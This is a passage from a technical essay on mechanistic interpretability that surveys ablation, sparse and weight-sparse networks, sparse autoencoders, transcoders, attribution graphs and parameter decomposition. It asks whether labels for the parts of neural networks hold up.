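Edits have side effects as well. Cohen and colleagues (2023) found that edited models often fail to draw the consequences of an edit. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may not place it in France. When Gupta and colleagues (2024) made many edits to the same model in sequence, it gradually lost earlier edits and general ability, then failed abruptly. They later traced the abrupt failures to a bug in ROME's code. We should still expect gradual loss from shared weights, because the keys in a real model aren't all at right angles, so each edit disturbs other memories a little. Language models seem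 to store facts separately enough that someone can change one with only slight damage to the rest of the model.

### Spare parts

A weakness of all ablation experiments is that the rest of the network keeps running and can react to the damage. In a 2022 study of GPT-2 small, an early language model, researchers disabled the attention heads that copied a person's name to the end of a sentence. Other heads, which had contributed little until then, started copying the name instead. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation after disabling whole attention layers, even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and might therefore lead a network to develop backup components.

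Suppose a head adds 2 to the score of the right answer, and a later head adds 0.5 while the first is working and 1.8 when it isn't. Removing the first head lowers the score by only 0.7, so an experimenter would credit it with about a third of what it normally contributes. Some compensation is just an arithmetic effect of the model rescaling the residual stream before it computes its answer. When one contribution disappears, the rescaling can enlarge the others.

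Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring what the head itself adds to the stream, or by holding later parts at their normal activations while removing the head. Without such precautions, a correct label can fail the removal test. Compensation might explain why removing "maths" units had so little effect, but it doesn't explain why removing the least active units had more.

### Networks trained to have separate parts

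Instead of searching an ordinary network for parts, developers can change the training so that parts form. One way is to charge the network for long connections, as evolution presumably does with brains. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing Is Believing*, gave every unit a position on a plane and trained the network to minimise

$$\text{prediction error}+\lambda\sum d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between units $i$ and $j$ (biases carry a similar charge). Every so often the procedure also swaps two units in a layer if that shortens the wiring.

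A network that had to calculate two unrelated formulas split into two halves, visible in a drawing of its connections. A network that added numbers modulo 59 formed three parallel branches. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, which suggests that the network combines their outputs. "Adds" would therefore be a poor label for a single branch, even though each branch is easy to see.

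Performance often fell only slightly. Accuracy on handwritten digits dropped from 98.5% to 98.0%, though the error on one formula grew about elevenfold. But each of these experiments runs on an ordinary laptop processor in two hours or less, so we can learn little from them about large models.

Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets a developer choose where a network learns from certain training examples by blocking changes to all weights outside a chosen region. In one demonstration, half of a network's internal encoding came to represent the digits 0 to 4 and the other half 5 to 9. After training, the developer can delete a region to remove what the network learned there. Someone must know which categories matter before training, because the labels determine what each region learns. The method can also reduce performance, because examples confined to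 one region no longer help to train the rest.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code without choosing categories in advance. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, leaving about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. A unit with only a few connections can't easily take part in many jobs.

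The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks and, for each one, removed as much of the model as they could without spoiling its answers, holding the removed parts at their average activations. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark has nine connections. One unit detects opening quotation marks of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark is used. Each of these parts has a job we can state in a few words. But the parts also have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and some respond to other things elsewhere in the training data, so they aren't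 completely dedicated to these jobs.

Another circuit computes how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from open brackets over the text so far. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close long nested lists wrongly. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is an unusually good test of a label because the researchers used the label to predict an error nobody had been looking for.

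Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the method ever to produce a leading model. Barez and colleagues reported in November 2026 that it was still difficult to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses models with about 416 million weights, but at most 90% of those are zero.

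Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied their single-weight test to two sparse models. Of the nonzero weights, 15% passed in OpenAI's model and 9.6% in a model trained on simple stories, compared with 1.5% in the ordinary version of the story model. So sparsity helps a lot, but most nonzero weights in these sparse models still have no reliable short description.

Training can also limit how many units are active instead of how many weights exist. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 units in each MLP layer to be active at a time. A language model described units from the passages that activated them most, then used the descriptions to predict whether the units would be active on new passages. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for units in an ordinary model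 that predicted text equally well, and 50% for guessing. Half of the circuits they extracted for single predictions needed 12 units or fewer.

This model needed MLP layers eight times as wide as the ordinary model's to perform equally well. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a narrower layer to imitate one of the sparse layers, each unit in the narrower layer mixed about 150 units from the sparse one, as we would expect from superposition.

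These experiments show that people can build networks whose parts have separate, nameable jobs. Finding such parts in an ordinarily trained network is a different problem, and a sparse model might solve a task quite differently from an ordinary one. To begin connecting the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer model, with translators between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar experiment with colons worked less well.

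### One skull, two networks

Ordinary networks may not have parts with separate jobs. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that conventional training tends to produce "fractured, entangled" representations. A representation is fractured if the network handles one idea with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if mechanisms that should be independent affect one another. The network that learned addition twice had a fractured representation with little entanglement.

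Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the position of a pixel and gives its colour. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, with no fixed target. They trained the other, with the same architecture as the first, by gradient descent to copy the finished picture. Because the input is just a position, they could display a hidden unit's output at every pixel as an image.

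In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and different units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Changing one weight can open the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output. The hidden units show irregular patches, and changing any single weight distorts the picture in a way that is hard to describe.

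Kumar and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had looked at the wrong parts, as someone would by studying the four-weight network one weight at a time. They redrew the activations along the directions in which the activations vary most, and they changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disorderly, while the bred one still changed in meaningful ways.

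That makes the reply less plausible but doesn't rule it out. The directions of greatest variation needn't be the meaningful ones, especially if a network represents more features than it has dimensions, and a random direction would almost never match a single mechanism. The networks are also tiny, and each learned only one picture. For language models, Kumar and colleagues rely partly on analogy and partly on the models' behaviour. For example, GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. Newer models make such mistakes less readily, but the skull shows that a network can produce perfect output even when its internal structure is disorderly.

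No test of behaviour could distinguish the two skull networks, but "controls the mouth" correctly labels a weight in one and no single weight in the other. The trained network may still have a mouth mechanism spread over many weights. That depends on whether there is a better way to divide the network, which we can't determine by inspecting its units and weights one by one.

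## Labels for directions in activation space

Step 2 of the argument against labels is that no way of dividing up a network yields parts that can be active on some inputs and inactive on others. The most popular reply is that such parts exist, but they are directions that involve many units, so researchers have to search for them.

Some versions of this reply are much stronger than they need to be to refute step 2. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, for example, discusses the view that we can usefully break down any mechanism in a network into directions that each have a specific function.

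### Learning a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that learns a long list of directions, its dictionary, from a large sample of the first network's activations. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the usual design. Let $x$ be the list of $n$ activations at one place in a language model while it processes one token. The encoder computes

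$$f=\sigma(W^{\text{enc}}x+b^{\text{enc}})$$

where $W^{\text{enc}}$ has one row for each of the $m$ dictionary entries, and $m$ is usually much larger than $n$. The function $\sigma$ turns negative sums into zero, and in some designs small positive ones too. The number $f_i$ is the activation of entry $i$, and for any one token nearly all of these numbers are zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild $x$. Each entry has a direction $d_i$ of length 1, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to their activations:

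$$\hat{x}=\sum_i f_i\,d_i+b^{\text{dec}}$$

Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and decoder together to minimise

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, which pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each $x$ from few active entries, but nobody specifies what the entries should mean.

Suppose an autoencoder used the three feature directions from the earlier example, spaced 120 degrees apart on a plane, in both its encoder and decoder. It would rebuild $x$ exactly whenever one feature was present. With two present, interference would halve both readings, so the decoder would produce half of $x$, and the squared error would be ¼.

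The penalty on activity also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. If one feature is present at strength 1 and its entry has activation $a$, the loss is $(1-a)^2+\lambda a$, which is smallest at $a=1-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.2$, the autoencoder gives an activation of 0.9 instead of 1. Newer designs avoid this by limiting how many entries can be active. TopK, for example, keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

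Leask and colleagues trained autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 small, where each token has 768 activations. Their largest dictionary had 98,304 entries, about 44 of which were active at a time. Replacing the real activations with this dictionary's reconstruction worsened the model's predictions 3% as much as replacing them with constant average values.

Researchers can identify a dictionary entry by a rule and remove it by subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the activations, and the entry is inactive on most inputs. These properties make it look like the kind of part that step 2 rules out. But an autoencoder describes only what is present at one place in the model, so we can't learn from it what the model does with an entry.

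### Imitating what a layer computes

A transcoder comes closer than a sparse autoencoder to describing what the model computes. It has the same design, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Each entry therefore has a condition that activates it and an effect on the layer's output, and together the entries can substitute for the layer's units.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, which covers all the MLP layers at once. Its features at layer $\ell$ read the residual stream $x^\ell$, and they can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one:

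$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}x^{\ell}),\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets a value to zero if it is below a learned threshold, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the predicted output of MLP layer $\ell$.

The links between layers make accounts of the model's computation much shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of length seven that consisted only of Copenhagen features activating one another. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this path with features in the first layer. However, in the longer account, Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other from layer to layer. If the original model does the same, the shorter account is wrong about how it works.

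Putting the transcoder in place of the MLP layers gives a replacement model. To study one prompt, the researchers add the transcoder's errors back in as fixed numbers. They also hold the attention patterns, which determine how much each head takes from each earlier token, at their original values. The output then matches the original exactly, and the effect of one feature on another becomes simple to calculate. A source feature $s$ contributes

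$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

to a target feature $t$, where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection for this prompt. Adding up all the contributions to $t$ gives its total input.

An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between nodes, which represent the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the likely outputs. The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the nodes and arrows that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the full graph explains.

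### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a transcoder with 30 million features to apply this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

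The researchers looked at the passages that activated each feature in the graph and the words that the feature made more likely. They then sorted the features into groups, which became the boxes of a diagram. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes some of the members:

| Box | Some of the features in it |
|---|---|
| Capital | Four that are most active on the word "capital", and one that is active on words for it in several languages |
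| Texas | Several that are active in different contexts to do with Texas |
| Say a capital | One that makes US state capitals more likely, and one that favours the capitals of countries |
| Say Austin | One that is active on landmarks in central Texas and makes "Austin" more likely |

Adding up the arrows between the groups gives a picture much like the reading diagram:

```
Dallas  --> Texas ---------+
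                           +--> say Austin --> "Austin"
capital --> say a capital -+
```

The Texas and "say a capital" features also raise the probability of "Austin" directly. Alongside the two-step route, the graph contains a weaker arrow directly from Dallas to Austin.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers then tested it on Claude itself. Claude normally gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. When they set the Dallas features to minus twice their normal values, the Texas features became inactive, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model favoured other state capitals, chiefly Albany and Sacramento. In another test, they suppressed the Texas features and added the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento" with 97% probability. Georgia features led to "Atlanta" and China features led to "Beijing",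 although the China features had to be four times as strong as those for the states.

This partly answers the Inspector Clouseau question of which of two available pieces of information led to a conclusion. On this prompt, the information about Texas contributed to the answer, and replacing it changed the answer as the graph predicts. The main weakness is that the experiments need large changes, pushing features to negative activations that never occur in normal use. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they have to push this far because their features capture only part of the mechanism. The experiments also fix the output of the MLP layers up to a chosen depth, so the direct effects within those layers match the graph automatically. The changes in Claude's answers are therefore better evidence than the agreement within those layers.

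Arithmetic gives a more demanding test, because researchers can check a feature on every sum of two numbers below 100. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the total. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model output 98, which has the right first digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should then have produced 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but the model output 91. The labels were precise enough to predict which part of the answer would change, but not to predict the new digit reliably.

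### Who draws the boxes

People decide which of the transcoder's features share a box. Lindsey and colleagues made the Texas box by merging several narrow features, none of which means simply "Texas", because they seemed to do the same thing on this prompt. They put the feature for landmarks in central Texas under "say Austin" because of its effect, though the passages that activate it would fit the Texas box just as well. In a graph about Michael Jordan, one box includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method could produce all the groups they needed.

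The researchers chose the groups before they ran the interventions on Claude, so they could not fit the groups to the results. But another researcher might have grouped the features in the same graph differently, and a group that makes sense for one prompt may not for the next. The first of the five tests for a label requires a rule that somebody else could apply. The individual features do well on this test, but the groups do not.

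The diagrams also leave out much of the model's computation. Without the added error terms, the replacement model for a small research model with 18 layers picked the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. That result is for the largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, and a test set that excluded tokens the original model predicted easily. The transcoder's average error was about 11.5% for that model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example graph, about 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt through features, and the rest started from error terms, which nobody can interpret.

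Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. One common reason for failure is that the graphs don't show how the model computes its attention patterns. For example, Claude correctly chose option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traces this choice to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)" but doesn't show how the model determined that B was correct.

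Where the graphs do apply, they predict the original model's behaviour fairly well over short distances. Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the predicted and measured effects on later features. They also made the same change in both models and compared the effects layer by layer. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (about 0.8 on a scale where 1 is identical), but the match got steadily worse after that.

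Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions of this work by researchers at five organisations, so the method doesn't depend on one company's models. It is less clear that the method needs a learned dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues found transcoder features much easier to interpret than units, even when they counted only the most active units. But Arora and colleagues later found that units give equally sparse descriptions, which suggests that this advantage may be smaller than it looked.

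### Longer dictionaries, narrower features

A label such as "Texas" would be more convincing if every careful researcher found the same Texas feature. One obstacle is that the features change with the size of the dictionary, which researchers have to choose. In an early example that Leask and colleagues cite, a small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, while a larger dictionary had three, for letters, digits and encoded text. Researchers call this feature splitting.

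Feature splitting can remove the feature a researcher is looking for. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features became less general as the transcoder grew. A related problem, feature absorption, can leave a general feature that misses some cases, such as a feature for US cities that is not active on New York or Los Angeles.

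The penalty on activation partly explains this. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes, each by a direction of length 1, with the colours perpendicular to the shapes. A dictionary with six entries can represent a blue square as "blue" plus "square", with a total activation of 2. A dictionary with nine entries can have a single direction for "blue square". The sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1 has length $\sqrt2$, so the total activation falls to about 1.41. Training therefore favours the nine combinations, even if the model itself uses colour and shape separately.

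Leask and colleagues tested whether a dictionary could contain *canonical* units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. To test completeness, they moved entries from a larger dictionary for GPT-2 small into a smaller one. An entry that lowered the reconstruction error added information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that raised the error overlapped with what was already there. In a dictionary with 1,536 entries, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in a dictionary with 768 entries.

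Researchers tested whether entries break down further by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in a larger dictionary. It described each direction using about four entries of its own. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of a direction's entries could pick the right direction out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the entries accounted for only 55% of the variation among the directions, so the Einstein direction seems to contain information that its entries don't capture.

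A label for a direction can be correct even if the direction can be broken down further, just as "engine" is a correct label for something with parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* questions whether there is one true decomposition at all. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which of them is the real division of the body. On this view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction and intervention, and they may need several. Leask and colleagues similarly recommend trying several dictionary sizes and using the one that suits the task.

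This is a good answer to feature splitting, where a broad feature and its narrower successors can both be correct, but it doesn't cover dictionaries that disagree at the same level of detail. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) also points to redundancy and hidden polysemanticity in dictionaries, which are faults at any level of detail.

### The same data, a different start

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When autoencoders with about 131,000 features were trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared across different runs. They conclude that the features an autoencoder learns are a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

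Autoencoders trained with the older L1 penalty on activations learned more consistent features across runs than TopK autoencoders did, even at the same level of sparsity. Researchers can therefore improve consistency by using the L1 penalty, though it may make activations too small.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging findings about the disagreement between training runs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. For each feature, they estimated the chance that a similar one would appear in a new run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most responded to rare details of how words are written. A researcher could therefore train several dictionaries and label only the features that recur.

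They also found structure among the unstable features. Suppose a model represents the days of the week as a loop on a plane. One run might place its directions at certain points around the loop and another run at points in between. The directions would differ, but both sets would lie in the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this kind of result with artificial data, where autoencoders recovered the right group of dimensions but divided it differently on each run. In such cases "day of the week" could be a good label for the plane even though no single direction in it should have its own label.

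### Dictionaries for random networks

A dictionary might produce sensible labels for any network, even an untrained one. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compares dictionaries for trained transformers with dictionaries for transformers with random weights. It finds that the usual automatic scores, which measure how well a short description predicts when a feature is active, don't distinguish the two.

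Even random weights turn different words into different patterns, and many regularities in text survive the scrambling. A feature that is active on the word "digital" could therefore accurately describe a random network's activations, even though the network has not learned to do anything with the word. A high score supports a label for what activates a feature, but it is not evidence about the feature's function. The experiment with Texas and California is harder to dismiss in this way, because a random network has not learned any capitals.

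Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised part of the dictionary. In one version the decoder's directions stayed at random values and only the encoder and the biases could learn. In another, the encoder stayed random. A third let the directions move, but only within a limited angle of where they started. The scores were close to those of ordinary autoencoders:

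| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the activations rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic score for short descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making precise edits to the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The result for edits matters most here because a successful edit is supposed to show that a feature has a role in the model. If edits work equally well with a partly random dictionary, their success doesn't show that the ordinary dictionary's features are the right ones.

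However, the third version is less random than it sounds, because it lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction can then have an overlap of 0.6 with a new direction at right angles to its starting point, which leaves plenty of room for learning. The other two versions each keep half of the autoencoder trainable, so they may also pick up real structure.

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were much more common than others, as in real text. Four kinds of autoencoder each rebuilt about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right directions. TopK was also the design that agreed less from run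 to run in Paulo and Belrose's comparison on real models, so consistency between runs may not indicate correctness.

The artificial test may be harder than the real task. With 20 features active in random directions in 100 dimensions, the typical error in reading one of them is about 45% of its size. With 160 features active in the 2,304 dimensions of the Gemma model the same researchers studied, the error would be about 26%.

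### Structure that the network doesn't use

Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) argue in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* that even if all these technical problems were solved and every researcher found the same sparse and accurate dictionary, it could still contain the wrong features. They distinguish features of the activations, which help describe the patterns at one place in a network, from features of the model, which the network uses in its own computations.

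Labels for directions in activation space can describe patterns that the network doesn't use, because activations carry traces of the data. For example, a network might have two inputs that always fall on a complicated curve. Even if the network processes each input separately, its activations will lie on a version of that curve. An autoencoder could capture the curve in detail, but every label would then describe a relationship between the inputs that plays no part in the network's computation.

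Computation also leaves by-products. Chughtai and Bushnaq use a layer that approximates $x^2$ with ten units, but two units are enough to see the problem. Let one unit compute $\max(x,0)$ and the other $\max(-x,0)$, and let the next layer read only their sum, which is $|x|$:

| Input | First unit | Second unit | What the next layer reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

An autoencoder for the two units would find one direction for positive numbers and one for negative numbers. This dictionary is as sparse as possible, needs no error terms, and would be the same in every run. But the next layer uses only the size of the number, so it treats 3 and −3 the same. Size corresponds to the diagonal between the dictionary's two directions, and nothing in the activations alone marks that diagonal as special.

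The coloured shapes raise the same problem. Whether a dictionary should contain "blue" and "square" or "blue square" depends on whether later layers read colour and shape separately. A commenter on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* pointed out that careful analysis of the activations could show that they split into colour and shape. The reply was that the split might exist without the model using it.

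A transcoder does better on the two units because it has to predict the layer's output. It would still need one feature for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, but both would have the same effect, so a researcher could see that the layer discards the sign. Chughtai and Bushnaq therefore list transcoders among the methods that use more information about the model. They doubt that the standard version of any public method handles all of their examples, but they accept that their argument isn't conclusive.

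In the Dallas circuit, changing the Texas features changed the answer, so later layers do use something in those directions. This shows that directions found in activations don't always merely reflect patterns in the data. Chughtai and Bushnaq prefer to look for the network's parts in its weights, which determine everything the network does with its activations.

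## Labels for pieces of the weights

If researchers divide up the weights instead of the activations, they might avoid labelling patterns that a network contains but never uses. They can write all the weights as one long list, then split it into several lists of the same length that add up to the original. Each of these lists is one part of the network.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, look for a network's mechanisms among these lists, which they call parameter components. They think a single component can store a whole fact, such as that the sky is blue, even if the fact involves many units in several layers. The component would matter only on inputs that require the fact. Step 2 of the argument against labels rules out such parts.

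Even the network with two memories in four weights can be split exactly in infinitely many ways, so a division isn't correct just because its parts add up to the weights. A unit-by-unit description is also an exact division, but Braun and colleagues reject it because it is needlessly long and many units respond to unrelated things. They prefer the division that gives the shortest account of what the network does on each input. In practice, each input should require as few components as possible, and each component should involve as few layers and directions as possible.

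One procedure splits a network's weights into components and estimates how much each contributes to the output on a given input. It then adds up the components with the largest contributions, runs the network with only those weights, and adjusts the components to bring the output closer to the original network's. The tests used tiny networks whose mechanisms were already known. One of these computes 100 simple functions with fewer than 100 hidden units, so each function can't have its own unit. The procedure recovered a component for each function with only small errors. It also worked on a deeper network in which single functions ran through several layers.

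The method was impractical for larger networks because each component is as big as the whole network, so decomposing a model with 10,000 mechanisms would need 10,000 times the model's own memory. Researchers also had to decide in advance how many components to keep for each input, and the estimates of the components' contributions could be wrong.

### Subcomponents and causal importance

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced these huge components with much smaller ones. They divide each weight matrix $W$ separately:

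$$W\approx\sum_c U_cV_c^{\top}$$

Each term in the sum is a subcomponent. It is a rank-one matrix, which means we can build it by multiplying every number in one list by every number in another, as we did for the two memories. Given incoming activations $x$, a subcomponent measures how far $x$ points along $V_c$ and adds that amount of $U_c$ to the output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition. If a mechanism needs several directions or layers, researchers have to group its subcomponents afterwards.

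Nobody has to choose how many subcomponents an input needs. Instead, a second network learns to predict the causal importance $g_c$ of each subcomponent on each input. An importance of 1 means that the output depends on the subcomponent. An importance of 0 means that we could remove any amount of it without changing the output. To test these predictions, the procedure keeps only a fraction $m_c$ of each subcomponent:

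$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,\qquad 0\le r_c\le 1$$

where $r_c$ is a random number. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays whole, while one with an importance of 0 can stay whole, disappear, or shrink by any amount. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the predictions so that the altered network still gives the original output. Predicting an importance of 1 everywhere would satisfy this trivially, so training also minimises

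$$\sum_c g_c^{\,p}$$

where $p$ is a positive number that the researchers choose. This penalty pushes every importance towards zero unless the output would suffer.

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, tried the method on a two-layer transformer with a simple task. A special token appears somewhere in a random sequence and again at the end, and the model has to output whatever followed it the first time. The first layer has to record, at the position after the special token, which token came before. The second layer has to use that record to locate the position from the end of the sequence and copy the token there.

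The subcomponents matched these steps. Each layer had one active subcomponent for what to look for and one for what to match. In the first layer, a third subcomponent carried the information. In the second, eleven subcomponents carried the identity of the copied token, with about five of them active at a time. Christensen and Smith explain that the model has to distinguish 128 possible tokens, which takes more than one direction. "Carries the token's identity" is therefore a better label for the group of eleven than for any one of them.

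### Why any combination must be removable

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses an imaginary lookup table to explain why removing all the idle parts together isn't enough. Someone could invent a separate component for every input in the training data, choosing its weights to give the right output for that input. One more component would make up the difference between the sum of these components and the network's real weights. Each input would then need just one component, yet the components would reveal nothing about how the network works.

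A network with a single weight is enough to show what goes wrong. It multiplies its input by 3. The lookup table has a component of 3 for the input 1, another component of 3 for the input 2, and a leftover of −3, so the total is 3. For the input 1, the second component and the leftover are supposedly idle:

| Idle components that we keep | Total weight | Output for the input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 3 |
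| Both | 3 | 3 |
| Only the one for the input 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Only the leftover | 0 | 0 |

The output is correct if we keep both idle components or remove both, but wrong if we remove only one. A single component of 3 that is active on both inputs passes the test, because it leaves nothing idle to remove. Two components of 1 and 2 would also pass if both were active on both inputs, but the penalty on importance is lower for the single component.

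The same requirement allows explanations of different inputs to be combined. If one set of components explains the output on one prompt and a second set explains the output on another, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. An explanation of a whole model could then be built from many small ones.

Nobody can test every combination of subcomponents, and random combinations may miss the most damaging ones. Suppose 100 idle subcomponents each change a score by 0.1, half of them upwards and half downwards, so they cancel out. Keeping random fractions of them typically produces an error of about 0.3, but keeping all the upward ones and removing all the downward ones produces an error of 5. Bushnaq and colleagues found that decompositions trained only on random combinations could do worse than random guessing under the most damaging ones. Their method, adversarial parameter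 decomposition, therefore also searches for damaging combinations during training and adjusts the subcomponents to withstand them.

An unlimited search would be too strict. In a network with superposition, we expect idle mechanisms to cause small errors that usually cancel, as in the example with 100 subcomponents. An unlimited search could always find a combination in which these errors add up. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore apply the same fractions to every text in a batch when they evaluate a decomposition, so the search can exploit a fault that affects many texts but not the accidental errors on one of them. They are not sure how well a good decomposition should withstand this search.

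They also added a penalty on frequent use. Two unrelated mechanisms that write in the same direction can add up to a matrix that still has rank one, and the first penalty gives no reason to separate them. If $s_c$ is the sum of $g_c^{\,p}$ over all positions in a batch of text, the new penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_c s_c\log_2(1+s_c)$$

A subcomponent that is fully important at eight positions contributes $8\log_2 9\approx25.4$. Two subcomponents that are each fully important at four positions together contribute $2\times4\log_2 5\approx18.6$, so training now favours the split.

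### A language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They decomposed all 24 matrices in its attention and MLP layers, but not the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 ended up in use and an average of 205 were active at each position in a text.

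The usual measure of a language model's errors is its loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability:

| Weights used | Loss |
|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 |
| Random fractions of the less important subcomponents | 2.84 |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

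Ignoring 98% of the subcomponents at each position raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token from 6.7% to 5.3%. The original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the active subcomponents leave out much of what it learned later, even though the drop in probability seems small.

The search for damaging combinations gave worse results. After 20 steps of searching, the divergence between the altered and original predictions was 0.83, where 0 means they are identical. At that level, a token that the original model predicts typically gets less than half its original probability. After 320 steps the divergence was 40.2, and the predictions had nothing to do with the original ones. So the supposedly idle subcomponents are close to idle under random removal, but some combinations of them still matter a great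 deal. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete resistance to such searches, but they think much more resistance than this is achievable.

They also compared their method with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. At the same level of sparsity, transcoders with standard training increased the loss more than the subcomponents did, under all three ways of counting active parts. The subcomponents' advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the transcoders on the model's final output too.

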